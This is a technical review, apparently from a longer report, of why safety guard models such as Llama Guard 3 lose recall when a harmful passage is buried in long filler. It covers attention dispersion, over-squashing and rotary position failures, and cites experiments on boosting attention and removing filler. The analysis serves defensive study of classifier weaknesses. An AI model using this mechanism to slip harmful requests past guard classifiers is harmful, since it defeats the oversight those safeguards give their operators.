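As the input grows, if $\beta$ falls further and further behind $\Lambda$, the difference in weight between the top two tokens disappears. If $\beta$ gets further and further ahead, the top token gets all the weight.

In the example with a gap of 12, all the filler enters the count at $t = 12$, so $\Lambda = \ln(32{,}768)/12 = 0.87$. Standard attention, with $\beta = 1$, is above this value, which fits the signal's weight of 83%. Adding the ten near-competitors makes $N(1) = 11$ and raises $\Lambda$ to $\ln 11 = 2.4$. Standard attention is now well below the critical value, and the scores would have to be 2.4 times as large for the signal to get about half the weight. The ten near-competitors determine this factor, and the other 32,757 filler tokens no longer affect it.

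How $\Lambda$ grows with length depends on how the scores of competing tokens change as the input gets longer. This explains why earlier studies had arrived at different laws:

| Distance between the top score and most other scores | Required factor grows like | Increase from 512 to 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Widens like $\sqrt{\ln n}$, as with normally distributed scores | $\sqrt{\ln n}$ | 29% |
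| Stays constant, as with equal filler | $\ln n$ | 67% |
| Narrows like $1/\ln n$ | $(\ln n)^2$ | 178% |

When all scores come from a normal distribution, the highest one moves away from the rest as the number of tokens grows, so attention needs less extra sharpening. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, proved the law in the middle row for a model in which every token is equally similar to every other. They also showed that too much sharpening does harm, because above the critical value each token in their model attends only to itself and the layer no longer passes information between tokens.

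Measurements on real models do not support a single law. Hayase and Karakida fitted the growth of $\Lambda$ as a power of $\ln n$. For Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training window of 8,192 tokens, the exponent was about 2.3 on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens and about 1.75 on inputs of up to 32,768. For a small GPT model trained on 1,024 tokens, it was between 0.5 and 0.7. These exponents roughly match the scaling that gave Qwen its best text predictions and the scaling that the small model learned when the factor for each position was trainable. But they are averages over many heads, and predicting ordinary text is a different task from finding a rare harmful passage. Hayase and Karakida also take the scores as given, so $\Lambda$ must still be measured for each new guard model.

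In the retrieval task from *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of filler. A small Qwen model had to recall a statement such as "the secret code of the river is 4821". It made almost no errors with neutral filler, but when statements of the same form replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across five models and 126,473 trials on shorter inputs, a measure based on the attention weight left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance dropped. The logarithm of length explained at most 8%.

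The Qwen model's performance barely declined until its attention weight on the right statement fell to about 0.35, and then it dropped quickly. This fits the idea that a network tolerates some dispersion before the filler outweighs the signal, but the experiment did not change the attention weights directly, so it cannot prove that they caused the errors.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of near-competitors. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same river, which left the question without a clear answer even for a reader who noticed both codes. Similarly worded statements about other things, such as the code of a mountain, caused very little loss in the shorter inputs, where the study could measure their effect separately.

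### When the wrong token scores highest

The top token in the gap-counting function is the one with the highest score, which may not be the signal. If a filler token scores highest, sharper attention puts more weight on that filler token. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) calls this a failure of resolution, meaning that the learned scores are not precise enough to rank the candidates correctly.

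Longer inputs make resolution failures more likely because each added filler token is another chance for an unusually high score. Suppose again that filler scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that the signal token scores 8 above their average. If the scores are independent, the signal ranks first about 98% of the time among 512 tokens but only about 35% of the time among 32,768. The gap needed to rank first grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, more slowly than the gap needed to get half the weight, which is about $\ln n + \sigma^2/2$. At 32,768 tokens, the signal needs a gap of about 8 to rank first and about 12.4 to get half the weight, so it can rank first and still get little of the weight.

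Running the same network with the softmax temperature set to zero shows whether dispersion or wrong scores cause the errors. All the weight then goes to the top-scoring token, which removes dispersion without changing the ranking. If accuracy recovers, the network had learned the right ranking but the softmax was spreading weight over other tokens, and if accuracy stays low, the scores themselves are wrong.

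Mohsenvand isolated dispersion with a task based on the card game SET, in which the network has to decide whether any two cards on a table complete a valid set with a card in hand. The candidates are pairs of cards, so their number grows with the square of the table size. Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of tables of 364 cards, which have about 66,000 pairs. At zero temperature, where all the attention goes to the highest-scoring pair, the same networks were right on 99.8%, so their ranking of the pairs was already almost perfect. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7% respectively.

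In another task, maximum retrieval, the cause was different. The network receives a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and must name the class of the highest-priority item. Veličković and colleagues had used this task to demonstrate dispersion. They trained a network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items, where it was 98.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 70.1% with 512 items, 22.6% with 4,096 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention weights spread out as accuracy fell, so dispersion seemed to explain the errors.

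Mohsenvand trained two kinds of network on this task, again on sets of at most 16 items. One compares priorities directly and counts, for each item, how many others rank above it. During training it used a soft count, in which a comparison can fall between yes and no. With the soft count, its accuracy was 42% on sets of 4,096 items. At zero temperature, the same weights were right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested, so the drop in accuracy came from dispersion.

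The other network was a copy of the softmax design from Veličković and colleagues. At zero temperature, it was still right on only 36.3% of sets with 4,096 items. Its scores rose with priority, but each class also had a small constant offset, equivalent to 0.002 to 0.006 on the priority scale. In a set of 16 items, the top two priorities differ by about 0.06 on average, so these offsets hardly matter and training does little to remove them. Among 4,096 items, the average difference is only about 0.0002, so the network often picks an item because of its class instead of its priority. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at this size to within half a percentage point.

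Mohsenvand's copies performed up to 18.5 points worse than the original network, so the 36.3% may not apply exactly to the original. Still, the result weakens the original demonstration. Attention did spread out, but eliminating dispersion entirely would have left most of the copies' errors in place. A drop in accuracy as attention spreads is therefore not enough to show that dispersion is the cause.

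The zero-temperature test works well in these small networks because they rely mostly on one attention step. It is harder to apply to a full guard model, where many heads combine information from several tokens. Restricting these heads to one token would damage the model even if dispersion were the only problem.

### Over-squashing depends on position

Dispersion concerns the attention weights of a single head. Over-squashing is a separate effect that arises from the routes information takes through all the layers of a decoder. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied how strongly the final activation at the last position responds to a change in one input token. They derived an upper bound on this response by summing over every route from the token to the last position, weighting each route by the product of the attention weights along it.

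A decoder passes information only forwards, so early tokens have more routes to the final position. With two attention layers, a token can reach the end through any position between its own and the last. In a 32,000-token input, the first token has 32,000 such routes and the second-to-last has two. Deeper networks multiply the difference. Early information therefore has more opportunities to survive, although each route may carry very little.

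Under dispersion, a signal's predicted attention weight depends on the number of filler tokens and the score gap, but not on the signal's position. Moving a harmful request from the end of a document to the start therefore doesn't change its predicted weight if the score gap stays the same. Over-squashing, however, predicts that the request will have more influence near the start. The two effects are connected because dispersion lowers the attention weights along each route.

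Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction by asking Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, or the first digit of a row of ones beginning with a zero. Gemini did much better on the first digit, and it began to get the last digit wrong when the row was only about 300 digits long. In many retrieval tests, though, language models do best when the information is near either end of the input. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to give recent tokens more attention.

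Gemini also made considerably fewer errors when the prompt hinted that the last digit might not be a one, or when the row alternated ones and zeros. Uniform rows are an extreme case because the network's representations of different inputs become nearly identical. When Barbero and colleagues added one more digit to a row of about 50 identical ones, the final activations in Gemma 7B changed by hardly more than the rounding error of the number format. They call this representational collapse. Varying the digits or inserting a comma after every third digit delayed it. Ordinary documents are far more varied than a row of ones, so the length at which models fail these tests is a poor guide to the length at which a guard model would miss a harmful request.

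The mathematical limit is derived by treating the attention weights as independent of the input, although a harmful request can change them. It is also only an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little influence on the output. Over-squashing is a reason to expect position to matter, but a position effect in a guard model could equally come from its position encodings or from where harmful text appeared in its training examples.

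## Whether dispersion causes missed detections

Dispersion can explain the misses only if a guard model's decision token attends less to a harmful passage as the input grows, the verdict depends on that attention, and restoring the attention restores the verdict. Measurements clearly show that the attention falls. It is less certain how much of the lost recall this explains, because raising the attention again has recovered only a small part of that recall.

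### How far attention to the passage falls

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of their guard models: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. For each input with a harmful passage, they recorded how the decision token divides its attention among the passage, the filler and the template (the instructions and formatting that a guard model receives with every input). They averaged these shares over all heads and layers.

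As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. The filler's share rose steadily, while the template's share fell slightly in most models. When copies of the passage filled the whole input, attention to harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. That fits dispersion, but almost any theory would predict it, because without filler only the template competes for attention.

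A fivefold fall may look too small for dispersion, since the input grew 128-fold. But softmax weight falls in proportion to length only if the passage has no advantage over the filler. The formula for several signal tokens gives the following weights for a 100-word passage, counting each word as one token and ignoring the template:

| Score gap | Weight at 256 words | Weight at 32,768 words | Fall |
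|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.3% | 128-fold |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | 16-fold |
| 4.4 | 98% | 20% | 5-fold |
| 5 | 99% | 31% | 3-fold |

A gap of 5 is more than enough at 256 words, so a head with that gap loses little weight until the filler becomes very long. The measured falls are therefore about what dispersion predicts for heads with gaps between 4.4 and 5. The comparison is rough because the measured figures average over many heads that hardly attend to the passage, whatever the input length.

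Gaps in real models can be even larger, depending on the filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured them in Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to the model family behind three of the six guard models. The model had to answer a question from one relevant passage among many others. In the heads that attend most to the relevant passage, that passage scored 7 to 10 above a repeated neutral sentence, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer.

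With 128,000 tokens of filler, these gaps would give a 125-token passage 52% to 96% of the weight if the filler repeats the neutral sentence, but only 0.7% to 1.9% if the filler is on the same topic as the passage. The Wikipedia filler in the guard-model benchmark probably falls between these two cases, because it is more varied than a repeated sentence but much of it is unrelated to the harmful passage.

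### Whether the verdict follows the attention

The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank along with the attention. In all six guard models, margins on harmful inputs were lower at 32,768 words than at 256, and in several models many fell below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". Inputs made of repeated passages showed no such general decline.

To check that these changes go together, Chen and colleagues averaged attention, margin and recall for each of the six models at each of eight lengths, which gave 48 data points. All three quantities fall as inputs grow, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. The researchers therefore also calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that a linear trend in the logarithm of length can explain:

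| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures fit a chain in which attention changes the margin and the margin changes recall. If attention affected recall only through the margin, the partial correlation between attention and recall should equal the product of the other two. That product is 0.54, close to the measured 0.56.

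The link between margin and recall holds almost by definition, since a model answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. The link between attention and margin is more informative, but controlling for length does not rule out an important alternative explanation. The 48 points come from only six models, each measured eight times. A model that is better at recognising harm may both attend more to harmful passages and give them higher margins at every length. That would produce a correlation even if changing attention never changed a verdict. Chen and colleagues accept that their correlations do not prove causation, because unmeasured factors could be involved.

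On the repeated passages, attention to harmful text rose with length, but average recall across the 13 guard models still fell. So recall can fall without any loss of attention to harmful text, unless the drop came mainly from the models whose attention the researchers did not measure.

Retrieval experiments also give mixed support. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, attention to the right statement predicted lost performance much better than length did. But among inputs with no contradictory statement, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in lost performance, though there was much less loss to explain. Harmless filler does not usually contradict a harmful request, so these inputs may be the closer comparison for a guard model.

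A model can also fail after it has found the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports a test in which 1,000 multiple-choice problems were extended to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B could copy 970 of the problems word for word, as many as when the inputs were short, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%. Copying is easier than classification here, because the model is explicitly told to find the text and can attend to it again for every word it writes. Still, the model could clearly attend to the problem text, so the lower accuracy must have at least one cause other than a failure to find it.

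### The heads that single out the passage

An average over all heads can hide a few that matter most. To find these, Chen and colleagues compared how much attention each head gives to a token of the harmful passage and to a token of filler:

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}}\,/\,n_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{filler}}\,/\,n_{\text{filler}}} .$$

Here $A$ is the total attention from the decision token to each part of the input, and $n$ is the number of tokens in that part. A head with $\sigma = 1$ gives the passage and the rest of the input equal attention per token, and a head with a much higher $\sigma$ gives the passage much more. The researchers ranked the heads by $\sigma$ at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks, and selected the top 5%. In Llama Guard 3, that is about 51 of 1,024 heads. Most of the selected heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the network.

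Attention to the passage is concentrated in a small share of heads. When the researchers ranked heads by their total attention to the passage, the top 5% accounted for 28% to 52% of it, depending on the model.

These heads mostly predate the safety training. Chen and colleagues compared each guard model with the general language model from which its developers had built it. The two ranked their heads in a similar order at 32,768 words, with rank correlations of at least 0.75, but the guard model's selective heads gave the harmful passage two to five times as much attention:

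| Guard model | Attention to the passage, original model | Attention to the passage, guard model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 25.1% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| PolyGuard | 5.7% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 3.6% | 10.9% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 3.1% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

All figures are for inputs of 32,768 words, and the attention figures are averages over each model's selective heads. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of such an input, so the guard models' selective heads give it roughly 10 to 50 times its proportional share. They can still pick out the passage, but most of their attention goes to the rest of the input.

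PolyGuard has both the highest attention to the harmful passage and the highest recall, but higher attention doesn't always come with higher recall. Llama Guard 3's selective heads give the passage more than twice as much attention as NemotronGuard V2's, yet Llama Guard 3 catches fewer harmful passages. The attention needed for detection may depend on how a model's later layers use it.

In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a general language model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to follow a path through a long list of links, finding the right link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The attention heads that specialise in retrieval still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but the attention they gave it fell sharply.

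This looks like dispersion, in which the right link still ranks high but gets little weight. However, the right link could be in the top 5% of 1,000 links and still have 49 others ahead of it, so some of the errors may come from wrong rankings.

### What happens when attention returns

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments that changed the attention directly. Both used harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, on which the six guard models had an average recall of 47.8%.

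In the first experiment, recall rose to 70.2% when the models could attend only to the harmful passage and the template. It fell to 24.0% when an equal amount of filler was visible instead of the passage. Having less text to process therefore does not explain the improvement.

The models flagged a surprisingly high 24.0% of the inputs with the harmful passage hidden, so some of the original 47.8% may not reflect detection of the passage. Compared with the 24.0%, the passage adds about 24 points in the full input and 46 points without filler, which suggests that filler roughly halves the passage's effect.

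Removing the filler did not bring recall all the way back to 78.6%, the share of harmful passages the same models caught in 256-word inputs. One possible reason is that blocking text can leave unusual gaps between positions.

This experiment shows that filler causes misses, but it cannot show that dispersion is the reason. The filler's content can also push the verdict towards "safe". In a decoder, filler that comes before the passage can also affect the passage's activations, because every token of the passage can attend to it. Hiding the filler may remove all of these effects at once.

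The second experiment was more specific. The researchers left the filler visible but multiplied the decision token's attention to the harmful passage in the selective heads, then rescaled the weights so that they again summed to 1:

| Multiplier | Change in recall, selective heads |
|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points |
| 4 | +3.8 points |
| 8 | +6.4 points |

Making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selective heads therefore affects the verdict, which is the most direct evidence that dispersion contributes to misses in guard models.

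The effect is small, though. Even the eightfold boost recovered only 28% as much recall as hiding the filler did, although average attention to the passage had fallen by no more than about fivefold. An eightfold boost is a large change. For example, it raises the passage's share of a head's attention from 10% to 47%.

The boost may have missed much of the relevant attention. It covered 5% of the heads and only the decision token, but information about the passage can also reach that token through other tokens. A larger boost might also have helped, because each doubling added at least as much recall as the one before. But we would also expect this result if most of the loss came from something other than dispersion, such as filler content that pushes the verdict towards "safe".

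Neither experiment included harmless passages, so the results don't show how much of the added recall came from the classifier getting better at telling harmful passages from harmless ones, and how much from it becoming more likely to flag any passage that receives more attention. Boosting attention to a harmless question about poisons might also change its verdict to "unsafe".

Ye and colleagues tested a broader boost on the path task. They used the retrieval heads to choose relevant tokens, then increased the attention to those tokens in every head. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 19% to 33%, compared with 57% at 4,000 tokens without the boost. Using random heads to choose the tokens gave only 20%. The boost recovered more than a third of the accuracy lost between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens it raised accuracy only from 1% to 2%. Some of the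 chosen tokens may have been the wrong ones, so these results do not show how much boosting exactly the right ones would help.

### Removing strong and weak competitors

Dispersion also makes a prediction about which filler matters. If text on the same topic takes most of the attention, removing it should help much more than removing unrelated text. Gao and colleagues tested this with two sets of question-answering inputs, both shortened from about 131,000 tokens to 47,000:

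| Filler removed | Same-topic text before | Same-topic text after |
|---|---|---|
| Same-topic passages | about 105,000 tokens | about 21,000 tokens |
| Random Wikipedia passages | about 26,000 tokens | about 26,000 tokens |

Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both sets, even though one kept all its same-topic text. Removing same-topic passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none were left. Dispersion alone would not predict such similar gains if same-topic passages competed far more strongly than random ones.

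The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured score gaps for the random passages. They measured gaps of 7 to 10 only for a repeated neutral sentence, and Wikipedia text may compete more. Still, shortening the input appears to help in some way that does not depend on removing the strongest competitors.

### A retrieval model that restarts positions

In all of these experiments, a longer input can also put the relevant text at a greater distance than was common in the model's training. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* largely avoids this complication, but it tests retrieval rather than classification. The model receives a collection of documents, each with a four-digit code, followed by a question, and must give the code of the document that answers it. The question indicates what to look for, whereas a guard model must recognise many kinds of harm from general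 instructions.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000 documents, or nearly a million tokens. They used at most 300 tokens of each document and restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each one. The question always starts at position 300, so adding documents does not increase the positional distance between the question and any document. Documents cannot attend to one another, so adding more does not change the activations of the correct document.

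Performance still collapsed. The table shows results for web search questions from the MS MARCO dataset. The last three columns describe layer 19, where the model begins to settle on the first digit of its answer:

| Documents | Correct answers | At least one head ranks the right document first | Attention to the right document | Its share of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 82% | 0.91 |
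| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 1.8% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.01 |

The attention column gives the median for six heads that carry the retrieval signal. The last column compares the size of the right document's contribution to the attention output with that of the whole output. The whole output shrank by only 36%, because content from other documents replaced what the right one no longer contributed. With 10,000 documents, the model still gave 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it was choosing wrong documents rather than repeating a default answer.

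At every size in the table, at least one head ranked the right document first more often than the model identified it. This is consistent with dispersion, but the ranking also became much worse, which dispersion within a single head cannot cause.

The study separates the two effects using the odds, meaning the attention to the right document divided by the attention to everything else. These odds fell by a factor of about 2,800 as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. Having 20 times as many documents explains a factor of 20, which alone would have lowered the attention to the right document from 82% to about 19%. The remaining factor of 140, which accounts for most of the loss in this layer, came from the right document's score falling relative to the others.

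Scores were worse partly because the larger collections contained more convincing wrong answers. The researchers built the full collection by adding 24 misleading documents for each question, and filled the smaller ones at random from the full one. A collection of 500 documents contains only about one misleading document for every four questions. The number of misleading documents per question therefore grew almost 100-fold, while the collection grew only 20-fold.

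Dispersion in earlier layers may also cause what looks like a resolution failure in a later one. The right document's highest attention score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, although its keys stayed the same apart from a negligible effect of the changing codes. The fall must therefore come from the query vector, which earlier layers compute partly by attending to the whole collection. If those layers mix in too much irrelevant content, the query becomes less specific and later heads rank the documents badly. Consistent with this explanation, the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs for different questions rose from 0.47 to 0.90.

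A comparison with a conventional search model helps to show how much harder the task itself became. This model, built from the same Qwen model and trained on the same data, turns each document and question into a separate vector and chooses the closest match. It never spreads attention over the collection. The percentages are correct first choices, and the largest collection has 10,000 documents, or about 8,600 for Natural Questions:

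| Dataset | Search model, 500 documents | Search model, largest collection | In-context model, 500 documents | In-context model, largest collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 95.5% | 20.2% | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| Natural Questions | 95.5% | 39.6% | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| HotpotQA | 99.0% | 79.5% | 97.0% | 0.5% |

On MS MARCO, most of the decline also occurs in the search model, so much of it may reflect how hard the documents are to tell apart. On HotpotQA, the search model lost fewer than 20 points while the in-context model lost more than 96, so most of the in-context model's loss must come from how it handles a large collection.

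Reducing the competition for attention reversed most of the decline. When the researchers limited the later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents, the in-context model's result on the largest HotpotQA collection rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. This supports dispersion much more strongly than the boosting experiments on guard models do. However, the model had trained on collections of exactly 256 documents, so some of the improvement may have come from returning the later layers to a familiar number of documents.

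## Positions beyond the training range

The retrieval model that restarted its position numbers failed even though it never met an unfamiliar position. Guard models normally number their tokens continuously, so a long document can also take them past every position in their training data. This is one of three position effects that are easy to confuse:

| Effect | Where it begins | Passages most at risk |
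|---|---|---|
| Unseen positions | Past the training length | Those far from the decision token |
| Preference for the start or end | At any length | Those in the middle |
| Hard window limit | At a fixed number of tokens | Those in the part that the software cuts off |

### Absolute and rotary encodings

The simplest position encoding is a lookup table. A model with learned absolute embeddings learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. The original BERT encoder has 512 entries in its table, so token 513 has no position vector, and the software has to truncate the text or stop with an error. A developer can add entries, but their values are arbitrary until the model is trained on longer texts.

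Most current guard models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, instead. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, lists its flexibility about length as one reason for its wide adoption. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score becomes

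$$e_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m=1}^{d_k/2} q_{i,m}^{\top}\,R\big((j-i)\,\omega_m\big)\,k_{j,m}, \qquad R(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $q_{i,m}$ and $k_{j,m}$ are the $m$-th pairs of the query and key. The two rotations partly cancel, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them. Each pair turns at its own speed, $\omega_m = b^{-2(m-1)/d_k}$ radians per token, where the base $b$ is often 10,000. The first pair turns by about 57 degrees per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree.

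The formula gives a score at any distance, so nothing stops the software from running a model past its training length. But the slow pairs then reach new angles. Take a pair that turns by 0.01 degrees per token, in a model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. If the query and key of a matching token are arrows of length 1 pointing the same way, the pair contributes the cosine of the angle between them after rotation:

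| Distance in tokens | Angle | Contribution | Within the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | Yes |
| 8,000 | 80° | 0.17 | Yes |
| 18,000 | 180° | −1.00 | No |
| 32,000 | 320° | 0.77 | No |

In training, a match in this pair always raised the score. At a distance of 18,000 tokens, the same match lowers it.

Fast pairs don't have this problem, because they complete many turns even in a short text. In a head with 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, only the 14 slowest do not complete a turn within 8,192 tokens.

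A larger base slows nearly all the pairs. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes raising the base from 10,000 to 1 million in the layers that attend to the whole input, to support windows of 128,000 tokens. Over that distance, the slowest pair turns less than 10 degrees, down from more than two full circles.

### What unfamiliar angles do to attention

Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when an attention head has nothing useful to pass on. Many heads then give most of their weight to a sink token, often the first token of the input, which adds little to the output. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) traces failures past the training length to the loss of these sinks. Within the training length, queries and keys form separate clusters that point away from each other, so ordinary tokens get low scores and the sink gets the remaining weight. On longer inputs, RoPE's extra rotation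 of the queries and keys scatters the clusters until they overlap. More of the ordinary tokens then get high scores, and in a model trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the sink's share of attention fell towards zero. The clusters remained stable without rotation.

This failure could look like dispersion, since attention moves to filler in both cases. But it does not seem to be widespread in the six guard models whose attention Chen and colleagues measured. Their "template" category includes the first token, and its share of attention fell only slightly in most models as the input grew. The shares are averaged over all heads, so a few heads could still have lost their sinks.

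Rotary encoding can also fail without unseen angles. If the base is small enough, every pair of dimensions completes its circle during training, so longer inputs produce no new angles. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with an unsuitable base can still predict text well on long inputs but lose the ability to retrieve distant information. The proposed reason is that a key similar to the query loses its advantage over a random key as the distance grows, and the base determines how far that advantage lasts.

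### Errors at familiar distances

A token can lose its score advantage even at distances that were common in training. Suppose that a signal token and a filler token would score differently at the same distance $\Delta$ from the decision token. The slow pairs give the signal an advantage of 3, and the fastest pair adds a part that changes with distance:

$$D(\Delta) = 3 + 4\cos\Delta .$$

The signal token scores 7 higher than the filler token at distance 0, but about 1 lower at distance 3. Over a long input, the filler token scores higher at 23% of distances. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) call this semantic reversal in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*.

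If the fast pair contributed less than 3, the order would never reverse. But fast pairs also let a head distinguish neighbouring positions, such as a name and the word just before it. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a given comparison of scores must, beyond some length, either reverse too often or fail to distinguish neighbours.

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the input grows, the probability that a key loses its advantage at another position approaches 50%. A larger base helps distinguish tokens but makes positions harder to distinguish. Like the dispersion lemma, this result describes what happens as inputs keep getting longer. Real models can still do well at the lengths in use today, as the small Qwen model did with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler.

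Some evidence suggests that adjusting the fast pairs helps. Wu and colleagues weakened or strengthened them in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining, and tested the models on 49 long-input tasks. The largest gains in accuracy were 20 and 25 percentage points. But these figures come from the best of several settings, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Even with the settings chosen this way, accuracy did not improve on about a third of the tasks.

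Most of the guard models in the benchmark are built on the same model families as the two tested models, but the tests did not include safety classification. Semantic reversal harmed reasoning tasks relatively more, while poor discrimination between positions harmed retrieval tasks relatively more. This suggests that reversal is the greater danger for a guard model, which has to recognise content more than exact word positions.

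### Interpolation and YaRN

Developers can keep the angles within the trained range by slowing the rotation. If a model trained on 8,192 tokens has to process 32,768, the extension factor $s$ is 4. Position interpolation divides every rotation speed by $s$. The pair from the example then turns by 0.0025 degrees per token, and at a distance of 18,000 tokens its angle is 45 degrees instead of 180.

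The disadvantage is that neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, because the fast pairs slow down too. YaRN, a popular alternative, treats the pairs differently:

$$\omega'_m = \Big(\kappa_m + \frac{1-\kappa_m}{s}\Big)\,\omega_m ,$$

where $\kappa_m$ is 1 for the fastest pairs, which keep their speed, and 0 for the slowest, which slow down by the full factor. Another method, NTK-aware scaling, changes the factor gradually from the first pair to the last.

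All three methods still change scores that the model has already learned to use. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, the match in the example contributed 0.17 during training but contributes 0.94 after interpolation by a factor of 4. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that these changes matter most in heads that match tokens by content, because these heads rely mainly on slow pairs. When they applied YaRN to a small Qwen model, attention in such a head shifted noticeably between the tokens around a needle.

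They also tested whether models could find needles beyond their training length without any training on long inputs. One model had half a billion parameters and received inputs twice as long as those in its training. The other was SmolLM, with 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The figures are the percentages of needles found:

| Position method | Half-billion model, one needle among several | SmolLM, needle test |
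|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| YaRN | 0.5 | 48.3 |
| Positions removed after training | 41.6 | 74.9 |

With YaRN, the model predicted text about as well as before but could not retrieve needles far from the question. It performed almost as if its input had been cut to the training length. Good text prediction is therefore weak evidence of good detection, because most words depend mainly on the words just before them.

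These results come from changing the rotation alone. Training on long inputs afterwards can improve them. Qwen3-8B officially supports YaRN, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* documentation lists a window of 32,768 tokens without it and 131,072 with it.

Slower rotation also assumes that the distances between related tokens grow with the length of the text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) found this to be roughly true of ordinary language, which could explain why such interpolation often works. But it can fail when the relevant distances do not grow. For example, the 40 tokens of a harmful request in a long document remain side by side however much filler surrounds them.

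### Models without position encodings

A decoder can work without position encoding. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the number of visible tokens differs by position, and later layers can use this difference to determine token order. Such models have no rotation angles that could fall outside the training range, but they learn more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues therefore trained with rotary encoding first, removed it from every layer, and continued training briefly at the original length. For the half-billion-parameter model, the first stage used 14 billion tokens and the second 2 billion.

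Removing positions gave the best results in the needle tests, but the half-billion-parameter model still missed more than half of the needles at only twice its training length. SmolLM also received an extra normalisation step in its attention layers, which may have contributed to its improvement. In Llama 2 7B, removing positions raised the average score on three question-answering and summarisation tasks to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for the best scaling method.

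An encoder cannot drop position encodings entirely. All its tokens can attend to one another, so without position encodings it would give the same result for any order of the words. A compromise is to remove only the slowest rotations. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that this hardly changed the performance of several language models. They also report that a larger RoPE base improves performance within the training range but worsens it beyond it.

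Removing position encoding from attention layers does not prevent dispersion. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) built a language model with no position encoding in its attention layers and rotary encoding in its other layers, which read the text step by step. The attention still spread over more tokens as the input grew, so they also used a form of log-length scaling.

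### A preference for the start and the end

Language models often find information near the start or end of an input more easily than information in the middle. This pattern exists before training and without distance-based encodings, so those encodings cannot be its only cause.

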